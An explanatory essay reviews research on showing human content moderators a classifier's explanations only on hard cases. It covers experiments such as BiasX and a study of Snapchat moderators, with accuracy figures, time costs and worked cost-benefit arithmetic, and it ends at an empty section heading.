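# Selective explanation: showing human reviewers a model's reasons only on hard cases

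## What an explanation is meant to do for a reviewer, and what it costs

Many organisations use an automated classifier to sort items that people then check, such as comments that may break a website's rules or payments that may be fraudulent. The person who checks or decides an item is the reviewer. Along with the classifier's output, the system can show the reviewer an explanation, meaning anything presented as the reason for that output. Selective explanation means showing explanations for only some items, and the trigger is the rule that determines which ones. One proposal uses difficulty as the trigger. Reviewers would see the explanation on hard cases, but only the item and the classifier's output on easy ones.

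The term "selective explanation" has two other uses. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, use it to mean choosing which parts of an explanation to show based on what the reader would find relevant. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in a different paper with the same title, use it to mean applying extra computation to the items where an explanation made with little computation is likely to be poor.

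### A flagged comment

Suppose someone comments under a news story that "Lady" Hillary "sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". A toxicity classifier gives the comment a score between 0 and 1. The best-known service of this kind is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Perspective will be available only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. An older version of Coral, a commenting system that used Perspective, warned commenters whose drafts scored above the site's threshold and let them rewrite. If the rewrite still scored too high, it went to a moderator, who saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment.

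The Clinton comment is a real example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of a harmful-content classifier. The classifier called it toxic, but the correct label was "not toxic". A moderator who removes it because of its high score makes a mistake, at least by that label. The score alone gives the moderator little to work with, because it doesn't show why the classifier flagged the comment. The hope is that reviewers who can see the reason can tell a good flag from a bad one.

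### Kinds of explanation

Highlighted words are the most common kind of explanation. Software estimates how much each word contributed to the score, often by removing words in many combinations and recording how the score changes, and then colours the words that mattered most. *Beyond Accuracy* describes the results for SHAP, a widely used method of this sort. SHAP highlighted plain insults in comments that the classifier flagged correctly, but in false positives it sometimes highlighted a single swear word or piece of political jargon that was harmless in context. If "deplorable" is highlighted in the Clinton comment, the moderator sees a high score and a nasty word that seem to confirm each other. The highlight doesn't show that the commenter is using Clinton's own word from the 2016 campaign against her.

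Highlights can also be too short. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) suggests that highlights could make moderators quicker and more consistent, but argues that a minimal highlight only partly shows why a comment is objectionable. It therefore adds a second network that tries to predict the verdict from the unhighlighted words, since success would mean the highlight has missed something.

Another option is to show similar examples from the training data, such as a similar comment and the label it got. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) tested this with pictures, adding a box around the feature that had influenced the classifier. The box changed how people judged wrong classifications, but only on certain ambiguous items. In one set of pictures, the average rating of how correct those wrong answers were rose from 2.83 to 3.04. One of the answers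 was "lemon" where the official label was "pot pie", and the box pointed at lemon pulp. It's hard to say people were fooled in that case, since the box showed them a reasonable basis for the classifier's answer.

Language models made written rationales cheap enough to consider at scale. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post reading "He's one of those people", where a model writes that the phrase refers to a minority group and implies that its members are undesirable. *BiasX* (2023) used GPT-3.5, prompted with six worked examples, to explain the stereotypes that toxic posts imply. It compared these explanations with ones written by experts and with a lighter version that named only the group under attack.

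Finally, the system can fetch evidence from outside the item, such as an encyclopedia passage or the earlier messages in a thread. How much this helps depends on the question, as two examples from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) show. A reviewer checking where Albert Einstein was born needs only a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm. But a reviewer checking whether a film review is positive can't tell from some highlighted praise, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

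### Overreliance and its opposite

Overreliance is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, as when a moderator removes the Clinton comment because of its score. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) call the opposite error, rejecting correct output, underreliance. Explanations can cause underreliance too. *Beyond Accuracy* includes another comment, which was correctly flagged, that tells an official "Do your damn job!" and then insults the official's abilities. If the explanation highlighted only "damn", a moderator on a site that permits swearing might well approve the comment. Fok and Weld call this pattern "right for the wrong reason".

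Fok and Weld also object to definitions of overreliance that depend on the outcome. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Following the advice then counts as good judgment in one case and overreliance in the other, though no lender could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the reviewer's strategy, meaning whether the reviewer went with whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. That seems correct for a single decision, but it matters less in most experiments, which use "overreliance" to describe averages over many items.

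Explanations often fail to alert reviewers that a model's verdict is wrong. Lai and colleagues review several experiments in which people followed a wrong model more often when it gave explanations than when it gave only its prediction, and others in which users found explanations distracting and slow to work through. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people who rely on the model this way are making a sensible trade-off between the effort of checking and the value of a right answer. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task from scratch, the explanation saves no effort, and some reviewers will skip it and accept the verdict. They predict that explanations should reduce overreliance more when the task is harder and when the explanation is easier to follow. Their account gives little reason to expect that a two-line rationale will reduce overreliance when the item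 under review is a one-line comment.

### Three meanings of "hard"

People who propose explaining only the hard cases can mean different things by "hard". Human difficulty is how likely an unaided reviewer is to decide the item wrongly. Model uncertainty is how likely the model is to be wrong, as estimated from its own output. Checkability is how easily a reviewer can tell from the explanation whether the model is right.

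The earlier post "He's one of those people" has high human difficulty because its words don't reveal who "he" is or which people are meant, so two careful moderators could guess differently. Model uncertainty may still be low. A classifier that has learned to detect insults finds none and returns a score close to 0, while a language model trained on text that uses the phrase as a slur may be just as confident of the opposite. Checkability is poor if the explanation only asserts that the phrase refers to a minority group, because the moderator can't tell whether that is true. Showing the preceding messages of the thread next to the post greatly improves checkability without changing how hard the post is for an unaided reader or how confident the model is.

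Model uncertainty is the only one of these that a system produces without extra work, so designers may be inclined to use it as a proxy for the rest. The documentation for ModsysML, a moderation tool, reproduces Google's notes on Perspective and describes two ways to use the score. A platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. This is a form of deferral, in which the model decides the items it is confident about and people decide the others. A publisher with a large team might review every comment but spend longer on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. A system could easily use the same range to decide when to show explanations.

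According to the same notes, the training label for a comment is the share of raters who called it toxic, so a comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic gets 0.6. A score near 0.5 can therefore be a confident prediction that people will disagree, as well as a sign that the model is uncertain. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is a further problem, because a badly calibrated model will give its worst mistakes scores outside the middle band.

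Cases that are hard for a model can also be hard for people. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) timed 1,854 American adults as they judged which of two posts was more likely to break a content policy resembling X's. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs and responded to difficulty in a similar way. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict one kind of difficulty from the other, though slow answers aren't necessarily wrong.

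### When an explanation is worth showing

Compare a reviewer who sees the post, the score and the explanation with the same reviewer who sees only the post and the score. Let D be the change that the explanation makes in the chance of a correct decision, and v the value of a correct decision over a wrong one. The expected gain from showing the explanation is then v × D. On the other side, let t be the seconds it adds to the review, w the cost of a second of review, and g the cost of producing the explanation. The explanation is worth showing when

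v × D > w × t + g.

As an invented example, suppose a moderator costs $18 an hour, or half a cent a second. If reading a rationale takes eight seconds and generating it costs a fifth of a cent, the right-hand side comes to 4.2 cents. If a correct decision is worth a dollar, the explanation has to raise the chance of one by more than 4.2 percentage points. If it is worth twenty cents, the required increase is more than 21 points, which hardly any explanation will achieve. A site that considers wrongful removals and missed abuse unequally harmful needs a separate v for each. The cost g is small for one comment but not for a platform's whole traffic. Kath and colleagues note that a call to a frontier language model can cost orders of magnitude more than running a small classifier.

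The idea is older than the current interest in explanations. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, which first appeared in 1995, developed it for NASA engineers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens. They defined the value of displaying a piece of information as the expected improvement in the operator's decision, minus the harm caused by the delay while the operator takes it in. For an expert who acts on everything displayed, information that would not change the action has no value. To predict what less expert operators would do, they had trainers build probabilistic models of what a trainee believes. Their software used a trusted model of the engines to work out which action was best, but a moderation system has no equivalent. Its best guess about a comment is the classifier's score, which is what the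 moderator is there to check. D therefore can't be calculated from the system alone, so someone has to measure it or find a stand-in.

Difficulty is the obvious stand-in, and a little algebra shows how far it can be trusted. Let e be the chance that the reviewer gets the item wrong without the explanation. Let r be the chance that the explanation turns a wrong decision into a right one, and s the chance that it turns a right one into a wrong one. Then

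D = e × r − (1 − e) × s.

D can never exceed e. On an easy post where reviewers err 3% of the time, even a perfect explanation gains only 3 points, less than the 4.2 in the example, so the difficulty proposal is right to withhold it. On a hard post with e at 40%, an explanation that corrects 30% of the errors and turns 5% of the correct decisions into errors gains 9 points. But r and s also change as posts get harder. If the model is wrong more often on those posts and its reasons still sound good, r might drop to 10% and s climb to 20%. D is then minus 8 points, and the explanation does harm even if making and reading it takes no effort. So a difficulty trigger works only if D rises with difficulty.

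Theory also gives a reason not to assume that D is positive. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from the item and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal reader, who has already extracted everything the item contains. It can help people only because they fall short of that ideal. They define an explanation's behavioural value as the causal effect of showing it on the quality of people's decisions, which is D averaged over a task. They reanalysed an older experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and found that highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Randomly placed highlights raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error, so the choice of words can't explain much of the gain. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, no type of explanation changed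 accuracy by more than about 2 points, and on beer reviews the larger effects were negative.

They also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to check the answer. They argue that an explanation that proves nothing about the item might still help by signalling that the model is unreliable and sending people back to their own knowledge. This argument is valid within limits, but for a moderator deciding one comment under time pressure, checkability still seems the safer design goal because it lets r rise without s rising too.

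The content of an explanation can greatly affect a reviewer's accuracy. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name cues in a conversation that an existing recommendation did not reflect, and to name none when no cue would improve on the recommendation by more than a set margin. This is close to the show-or-withhold rule, with the gain calculated for an ideal decision-maker. In their experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. People were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% with the cues added. When shown a stronger model's bare prediction instead, they were right 48.2% of the time, although that prediction carried more information about the answer than any of the cues.

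These results give the difficulty proposal some support. Explanations helped people spot fake reviews, which they did poorly unaided, but didn't help on product reviews, where explanations added little to what people could already work out. But this comparison is between tasks, and a trigger has to select posts within one task for one team of moderators. That requires sorting the posts by difficulty and measuring D at each level.

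## Toxic posts: the experiment that led to the proposal

In *BiasX* (2023), Yiming Zhang and colleagues sorted social media posts by difficulty and measured how explanations affected people at each level. They found that explanations written by experts made people more accurate on hard posts but not on easy ones, and slowed them down by about four seconds a post. They suggested that a working system could save time by explaining only the hard posts.

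### Thirty posts

The researchers took their posts from SBIC, which *BiasX* describes as about 45,000 posts from Reddit, Twitter, hate sites and elsewhere, with labels for toxicity and notes on the group that each toxic post targets. They chose ten easy posts and twenty hard ones. A post counted as hard if a person using a simple rule of thumb, such as looking for swear words, would probably misjudge it. Ten of the hard posts are toxic but easy to miss. In one, someone asks for "one of the boys" to carry something out because it's too heavy for the person they are talking to, which implies that women are weak. The other ten look toxic but are harmless, like a complaint about a rainy autumn written mostly in capital letters and swear words.

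To find candidates, the researchers trained a classifier on the collection, ran it on posts it hadn't seen, and kept the ones it got wrong. Two of the researchers then threw out posts whose official label looked mistaken and picked twenty that they agreed were hard but had a clear right answer.

Making a list of known mistakes requires already having the right answers, and the list may include posts the classifier was quite confident about, so it doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. *BiasX* therefore tests what explanations do on hard posts, but not how well a system could pick those posts out, which other experiments study. Reviewers did struggle with the posts the procedure found. Without help, they chose the right label 85.4% of the time on easy posts, 56.0% on hard non-toxic posts and 44.1% on hard toxic ones.

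The ten easy posts are very easy to judge. Five are open hatred, mostly with slurs, and five are bland remarks such as thanks for a retweet. A real moderation queue also has many posts in between, and the experiment included none of them.

### Four displays

The reviewers were 454 American crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, not professional moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) later studied professionals in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Each crowdworker had completed four rounds of training and correctly labelled two easy posts. All of them then judged the same thirty posts, using four labels. "Allow" was for inoffensive posts, and "Lenient" was for angry or profane posts without prejudice. "Moderate" was for prejudice and stereotypes, and would put a warning in front of the post. "Block" was for hate speech and incitement, and would hide the post from everyone.

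The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to one of four displays:

- the post alone
- the post and the group it targets, as named by GPT-3.5
- the post, the target group and a sentence on what the post implies, both from GPT-3.5
- the same two items written by two of the researchers, who acted as the experts

For a harmless post, the target group is listed as "N/A" and the sentence gives a reason to leave the post up, for instance that it contains swearing but no prejudice.

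This format reveals a verdict, since an explanation that names a target group implies that the post is toxic and "N/A" implies that it isn't. Reviewers who saw the post alone got no verdict, because *BiasX* didn't show anyone a classifier's score. So the experiment doesn't quite measure D, which compares reviewers who all see the model's output. Part of any benefit could come from learning the answer rather than the reason for it, especially with the expert explanations, which were always correct. The experiment had no group that saw the experts' verdicts without their reasons, which would have separated the two effects. The toxicity experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that a verdict alone does little, since a stronger model's prediction left people no more accurate than before.

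### Accuracy and time

The table shows how often reviewers chose the right one of the four labels, and their median time per post.

| Display | Hard toxic | Hard non-toxic | Easy | All posts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% | 10.6 s |
| Target group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% | 14.6 s |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% | 15.0 s |
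| Expert explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 14.9 s |

Expert explanations raised reviewers' accuracy by 7.2 points on hard toxic posts and 7.7 on hard non-toxic ones, but accuracy on easy posts was a point lower. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on hard toxic posts, but it fell by 2.1 on hard non-toxic posts and by 0.3 on easy ones. These changes cancelled out over all thirty posts, so reviewers with GPT-3.5's explanations were exactly as accurate as those with no explanations, and they took about 40% longer.

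A rough calculation, not in *BiasX*, puts the margin of error for a difference between groups at about 4 points on hard posts and 3 points on easy ones. It assumes that the answers are independent and that the four groups were about equal in size, so that each group gave some 1,130 answers on each kind of post. Both expert gains on hard posts exceed the margin. The one-point drop on easy posts doesn't, and neither does any change from GPT-3.5's full explanations. The margin accounts only for chance in which reviewers took part. The experiment used just ten posts of each kind, and another ten might have given different results.

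The gains are modest, given that the explanations were never wrong. Unaided reviewers made the wrong decision on 55.9% of hard toxic posts. The experts' explanations added 7.2 points, so they must have corrected at least 13% of those errors. They may have corrected more and caused some new ones, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because nobody saw the same post both with and without an explanation.

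Explanations could have improved accuracy on easy posts, since 14.6% of unaided answers were wrong. Many of these mistakes were probably about severity. *BiasX* also reports a more lenient score, which counts an answer as correct if it rightly classes the post as toxic ("Moderate" or "Block") or non-toxic ("Allow" or "Lenient"). By that measure, reviewers with expert explanations got 97.0% of the easy posts right, compared with 84.4% for the exact label. A sentence about an implied stereotype doesn't tell reviewers whether an obviously hateful post deserves a warning or a block.

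Reading can't account for most of the lost time. Showing only the target group added just a word or two to the screen but slowed reviewers by 4 seconds, almost as much as a full explanation did. Of the reviewers who saw only the group, 56% agreed that the task was mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. Their accuracy on easy posts was also 3.9 points lower than with the post alone, which is more than the margin of error. *BiasX* attributes the extra seconds to thinking. That seems plausible, because reviewers who see "women" next to a post, with no reason given, have to work out why it's there. If so, a platform won't save the time by shortening its explanations, and would have to leave some of them out.

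### When the explanation is wrong

GPT-3.5's explanations gave the right verdict on all ten easy posts, nine of the ten hard non-toxic posts, and only six of the ten hard toxic posts, where reviewers were also least reliable.

One of the hard toxic posts calls Alabama the place "where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". Eharmony is a dating site and Ancestry is a family-tree site, so the joke is that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 gave the target group as "N/A" and explained that the post makes a joke about two unrelated websites. Among reviewers who saw the post alone, 55.4% judged it toxic. The share was 39.8% with GPT-3.5's explanation and 60.0% with the experts' explanation. This overreliance on GPT-3.5 is understandable, because someone who hasn't got the joke can easily accept a calm, literal account of it.

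When the same model was right, its explanation could be as useful as an expert's. Another post says that a person who takes off "his makeup and clothes" is still biologically a man. Only 39.7% of unaided reviewers flagged it. The share rose to 58.1% with the experts' explanation and to 60.2% with GPT-3.5's, which was that the post implies trans women aren't real women.

By the two-way measure, reviewers got 56.4% of the hard toxic posts right with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1% with the experts'. If GPT-3.5's six correct explanations worked as well as the experts' did on average, reviewers were right only about 45% of the time on the four posts where GPT-3.5 was wrong. This estimate is crude because those four posts may have been harder, but it fits the Alabama result. The results also show that reviewers weren't simply copying the explanations. They could have scored 100% by following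 every expert explanation, but they rejected more than a third of them on hard toxic posts.

Hard non-toxic posts are more puzzling, because accuracy fell with GPT-3.5's explanations even though nine of the ten were correct. Reviewers seem to have had trouble mainly in choosing between "Allow" and "Lenient". Those given GPT-3.5's explanations were 9.8 points less accurate than those given the experts' at choosing the exact label, but only 2.4 points less accurate at judging whether a post was toxic (77.7% against 80.1%). So GPT-3.5's explanations probably didn't cause many more wrongful removals than the experts' did, but they were less helpful for judging how mild a post was.

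Reviewers' survey answers don't show that they could tell good explanations from bad ones. When asked whether the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, 78.1% of those given expert explanations and 77.1% of those given GPT-3.5's agreed. A platform that relied on moderators' opinions of the explanations would not have learned which were better.

More liberal reviewers scored higher on all three kinds of post. On hard toxic posts, the most accurate political group got 53.5% and the least accurate 39.5%, a gap about twice as large as the gain from expert explanations. Some of the apparent difficulty of these posts for reviewers must be disagreement with the researchers about what counts as prejudice. Explaining the implied stereotype won't persuade a reviewer who already understands it and doesn't object to it.

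### Explaining only the hard posts

*BiasX* argues that slower decisions are acceptable, up to a point, when the stakes are high. It proposes future work on "selectively introducing explanations on hard examples", so that accuracy could improve without slowing the review of every post.

An invented example shows why this is attractive. The calculation isn't in *BiasX*, but it uses the effects *BiasX* measured. The example is a queue of 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hard toxic, 50 are hard non-toxic and 900 are easy. Reviewing them all without explanations takes 10,600 seconds, or just under three hours, and produces about 819 correct decisions.

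Showing expert explanations on the 100 hard posts would produce 50 × 0.072 + 50 × 0.077, or about 7.5, more correct decisions. Each explanation adds 4.3 seconds, so the total time would rise by 430 seconds, or 4%.

Showing expert explanations on every post takes 4,300 extra seconds, or 41% more. If the one-point drop on easy posts is real, reviewers make 9 fewer correct decisions on the 900 easy posts, and the site ends up slightly worse off than with no explanations. If the drop is due to chance, the site gets the same 7.5 extra correct decisions as it would by showing explanations only on hard posts, but uses ten times the extra time. At half a cent a second, each additional correct decision costs about 29 cents in reviewer time when only the hard posts have explanations, and about $2.90 when every post does. A site that values a correct decision at a dollar should therefore show explanations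 only on the hard posts.

GPT-3.5's explanations offer hardly any gain. Showing them only on the hard posts adds 50 × 0.024 − 50 × 0.021, or about 0.15, correct decisions and takes 440 extra seconds. Showing them on every post takes 4,400 extra seconds and, at face value, leads to between two and three fewer correct decisions. Showing them only on the hard toxic posts would add 1.2 correct decisions for 220 extra seconds, but a system that could tell which hard posts were toxic wouldn't need to ask a reviewer.

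That last problem affects the whole example, which assumes that the system knows exactly which posts are hard. In *BiasX*, the hard posts are those that a toxic-or-not classifier got wrong. A system that could identify its own mistakes perfectly could reverse those verdicts itself, with little need for explanations or reviewers. A real system has to use weaker evidence to decide which posts are hard, so it will miss some hard posts and explain some easy ones.

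The example also uses one median time for all posts, because *BiasX* doesn't report times separately for each kind. If explanations slow people down more on hard posts, the selective scheme saves less time than it seems to. The example treats medians as if they were averages and assumes that one post in ten is hard.

The proposal also assumes that explanations will work the same way when reviewers see them on only some posts. *BiasX* did not test this, because each reviewer saw the same display on all thirty posts. A moderator who learns that explanations appear only on tricky posts might usefully slow down when one shows up, but might also start approving everything else without much scrutiny, including hard posts that the trigger missed.

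Writing the explanations also takes time. The experts had to decide each post before they could explain it, and even at one minute each, a hundred explanations would take 6,000 seconds. No platform would pay an expert to write a hint for a crowdworker when the expert could judge the post directly. The expert results are best read as a target for models. *BiasX* notes that GPT-4, which was new at the time, reached 80% on the hard toxic posts, compared with 60% for GPT-3.5, but it didn't test GPT-4's explanations on people.

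### Choosing words instead of cases

*BiasX* cites the paper by Lai and colleagues for the idea of explaining only hard examples. Zhang worked on both papers and so would have known the cited experiments, but they don't test that idea. Reviewers saw an explanation on every item, and the experiments varied how much of it the system greyed out.

Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a deliberately undertrained classifier that was right 85.2% of the time. The ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words that most influenced the classifier's prediction, in blue for positive and red for negative. These often included words like "this" and "to", which people wouldn't count as evidence. Lai and colleagues therefore asked people which words in ten sample reviews were relevant, trained a small model to predict their answers for other words, and greyed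 out the highlights on words it predicted people would find irrelevant.

In one experiment with 161 people, the system used the pooled opinions of earlier participants. The classifier had misclassified half of the film reviews each person saw. When each person got a different random selection, greying out words raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. People took as long as before. Accuracy and overreliance probably improved because the words people find irrelevant are often the ones that caused the classifier's errors. On the reviews it misclassified, greying out words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the true answer from 35.9% to 43.5%.

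This is good evidence that removing parts of an explanation can improve it. It doesn't show whether easy items should go without an explanation, and since removing parts saved no time, it doesn't address the *BiasX* researchers' concern about time either.

When everybody judges the same few items, one or two of them can distort the result. Lai and colleagues ran the same comparison on a fixed set of twenty film reviews, and the benefit disappeared. They looked into an earlier experiment with that set and found that people's mistakes were concentrated on two of the reviews. *BiasX* also gave everybody the same posts, with only ten of each kind. A change of 18 points on a single post, like the one the experts achieved on the post about makeup and clothes, moves a ten-post average by nearly 2 points.

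### Later experiments

The most obvious objection to *BiasX* is that it used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and that a modern one would have interpreted the joke about Alabama correctly. Later experiments have used better models or better explanations, but they mostly report averages over all their posts.

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, used GPT-4o to mark up training posts with tags for the writer's intent, such as a threat or a derogatory remark, and for any group mentioned. They trained a smaller model on these tags and used its output as the highlights. Then 100 crowdworkers each judged whether about 63 posts were hate speech. Five senior moderators had chosen the posts, keeping only those on which at least four agreed.

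Intent highlights raised accuracy from 67% to 79% and the average time per post from 27.0 to 33.3 seconds. That is about 52 seconds for each additional correct decision, close to the 58 seconds for expert explanations on the hard posts in *BiasX*, although here a trained model produced the highlights instead of an expert. Highlighting the target group raised accuracy by only one point and added 7 seconds per post, the second disappointing result for naming the group without saying what is wrong. Randomly placed intent highlights left accuracy at 66%. Random highlights had worked nearly as well as real ones on fake hotel reviews, but on hate speech the choice of words evidently matters.

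The study doesn't show whether the gain came from hard posts or easy ones. Unaided people got a third of the posts wrong, while reviewers with expert explanations in *BiasX* got only 3% of the easy posts wrong by the same two-way measure. So the average post was probably fairly hard, and the result is consistent with explanations helping most on hard posts.

Better models can still give reasons for the wrong answer. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) raised the concern that a model's explanation could convince a moderator that a harmless post is hateful. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators gave Claude's and Llama-based models' explanations of hate speech about equal scores, and some commented that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. Exaggeration would do the most damage on posts that look toxic but aren't, where GPT-3.5's explanations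 had already failed to help. However, the annotators rated the explanations without using them to make decisions, and in *BiasX* people's opinions of the explanations poorly predicted their effect.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a wrong explanation does and tested a remedy. Their 450 participants used a mock social network to report illegal posts and pick the provision of German law each post broke. One version of the assistant suggested a single provision and gave a reason. Another listed arguments for and against several provisions and recommended none. Each person who had an assistant got correct help on one illegal post and help containing a planted error on another.

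With a single suggestion, people picked the right provision 86.7% of the time when the assistant was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. With arguments on both sides, the figures were 82.0% and 74.0%. People resisted the planted errors much better, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments. However, when the assistant was right, the median decision took longer with arguments on both sides (236 seconds) than with a single suggestion (204 seconds).

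Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that a system might reserve the two-sided display for cases where the model's confidence is low, several categories look likely, or the user disagrees with the suggestion. This resembles the *BiasX* proposal, except that the trigger chooses between a short explanation and a longer one. Their figures imply that, ignoring time, the two-sided display gives higher accuracy than a single suggestion when the assistant is right less than about 86% of the time. If the assistant were right on 95% of the posts it is confident about and on 60% of the rest, a single suggestion would give 84.7% accuracy on the confident posts, compared with 81.6% for the two-sided display. On the uncertain posts, the single suggestion would give 70.4% and the two-sided display 78.8%.

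These projections are based on errors that the researchers planted without regard to how hard each post was. Real errors tend to fall on posts that people also find hard, and both displays might do worse on those. The 4.7-point advantage of the single suggestion when the assistant is right could also be due to chance. If it is, the two-sided display doesn't reduce accuracy anywhere, and the only reason not to show it when the assistant is confident is the extra half minute it takes.

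## Professional moderators at Snapchat: explanations that save time

The crowdworkers in *BiasX* took about four seconds longer on a post when it came with an explanation. Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, none of them new hires, and found that one explanation format made them faster. This weakens the case for showing explanations only on hard posts, because the main reason to withhold them on easy posts is to save time.

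### Policy rules and tagged words

Each moderator judged whether 2,400 text posts broke the platform's policy. They saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with tagged words. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the policy version gives a definition of dehumanising speech that would be the same for any post of that type. The tagged version marks "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three settings varied, and no moderator saw the same post twice. Afterwards the moderators answered a survey on how they had used the explanations.

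| | Policy rule | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | 0.02 s (no real change) | 1.34 s faster |
| Moderators who got faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who got slower | 7 | 3 |
| Said they used it consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Said they used it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored it | 3 | 2 |

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. Allowing for chance, the true saving for these moderators is probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds per post. Another team could easily get a different result, since the tags slowed three people down and made no clear difference to thirteen. All three who slowed down saw the tags in their first block, when they were still getting used to the posts.

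Neither format changed accuracy significantly. Overall accuracy is a weak test of overreliance, though, because 90% of the posts did break the policy, and a moderator who agreed with every flag would have scored 90%. The 80 harmless posts in each block are a better test. For one of them, "Women like me are scum? Shut up", the researchers deleted the tag that marked "Shut up" as disagreement and left the tags that made the post look hateful. Accuracy on the harmless posts didn't change significantly either, but with about 2,000 such judgments per setting, a drop of less than roughly 3 percentage points could have gone undetected.

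The tags came from people who had annotated an existing dataset. The researchers didn't use a model because the best published one scored only about 53% on a combined measure of precision and completeness, and its mistakes could have hidden the effect of good explanations. They still included some errors deliberately. Besides the 10% of posts that were harmless, another 10% broke the policy but had a wrong explanation. The time saving was therefore measured with explanations that were right four times in five. Almost half of the moderators also said the posts differed from their usual work in slang and topic.

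### What a trigger would save

In the rule for when to show an explanation, t is the time the explanation adds. Here t is negative because the tags save 1.34 seconds. At half a cent a second, that saving is worth about two-thirds of a cent, so tags that cost less than that to produce are worth showing even if they never correct a decision.

On a queue of 1,000 posts, tags would save about 22 minutes. If they save as much time on easy posts as on hard ones, a trigger that withheld them on the 900 easiest would reduce the saving to just over two minutes. Calabrese and colleagues didn't sort the posts by difficulty, so the saving may differ between easy and hard posts. It could be largest on easy posts, where a tag on an obvious threat lets the moderator confirm the violation and move on. A difficulty trigger would then remove the tags where they save the most time.

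A platform might still withhold tags on easy posts if the tags caused mistakes or cost too much to produce, but it couldn't justify the trigger by the time saved. The policy rule doesn't justify the trigger any better, since showing the rule on every post didn't measurably slow the moderators.

The reviewers' experience probably also matters. The intent highlights that Carvallo and colleagues tested look much like Snapchat's tags, yet they made crowdworkers slower and more accurate. A likely reason is that newcomers learn from the tags what counts as hate speech, which takes time but prevents errors, while professionals who already know the policy only need to find the offending words. However, the two experiments used different posts and software, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

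### Highlights on Wikipedia comments

Crowdworkers sometimes get faster too. For *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), Carton, Mei and Resnick recruited 480 of them in 2018. Each read 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and guessed what share of an earlier group had called each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately picked many comments that their neural network had misjudged, so it chose the right range only 37.5% of the time.

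| Display | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 54.4% | 27.6% | 10.16 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 35.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 9.95 |

Adding highlights to the prediction left accuracy unchanged and saved 1.92 seconds, or 16%. Carton and colleagues describe this as a lighter cognitive burden, although they measured only time. People who saw both the prediction and the highlights were barely faster than those who saw only the comment. The prediction had slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and the highlights removed the delay. Some of the extra time in *BiasX* may have the same cause, since its explanations also revealed a verdict.

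Highlighting words from a fixed list of toxic terms, whatever the context, worked about as well as the neural network's own highlights. So for a platform that only wants speed, g could be close to zero.

The faster reviews had a possible drawback. People who saw highlights without a prediction missed more toxic comments than people who saw neither, although they also made fewer false accusations. Carton and colleagues suggest that these reviewers concentrated on the red words and overlooked the rest. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar shift in an eye-tracking experiment. With explanations on screen, the 16 participants looked more at the AI's advice and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check. Snapchat's moderators seem to have been aware of this risk, since they stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context.

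Carton and colleagues' network also provided a rough version of selective explanation, since it highlighted little or nothing in comments it scored as harmless. Showing the highlights made people less likely to agree when the network called a comment toxic, but more likely to agree when it called one harmless. People questioned the highlighted evidence and took a lack of highlights as a sign that the comment was harmless. This supports the earlier worry that a difficulty trigger would make moderators less careful with the hard posts it misses.

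### Letting the reviewer decide

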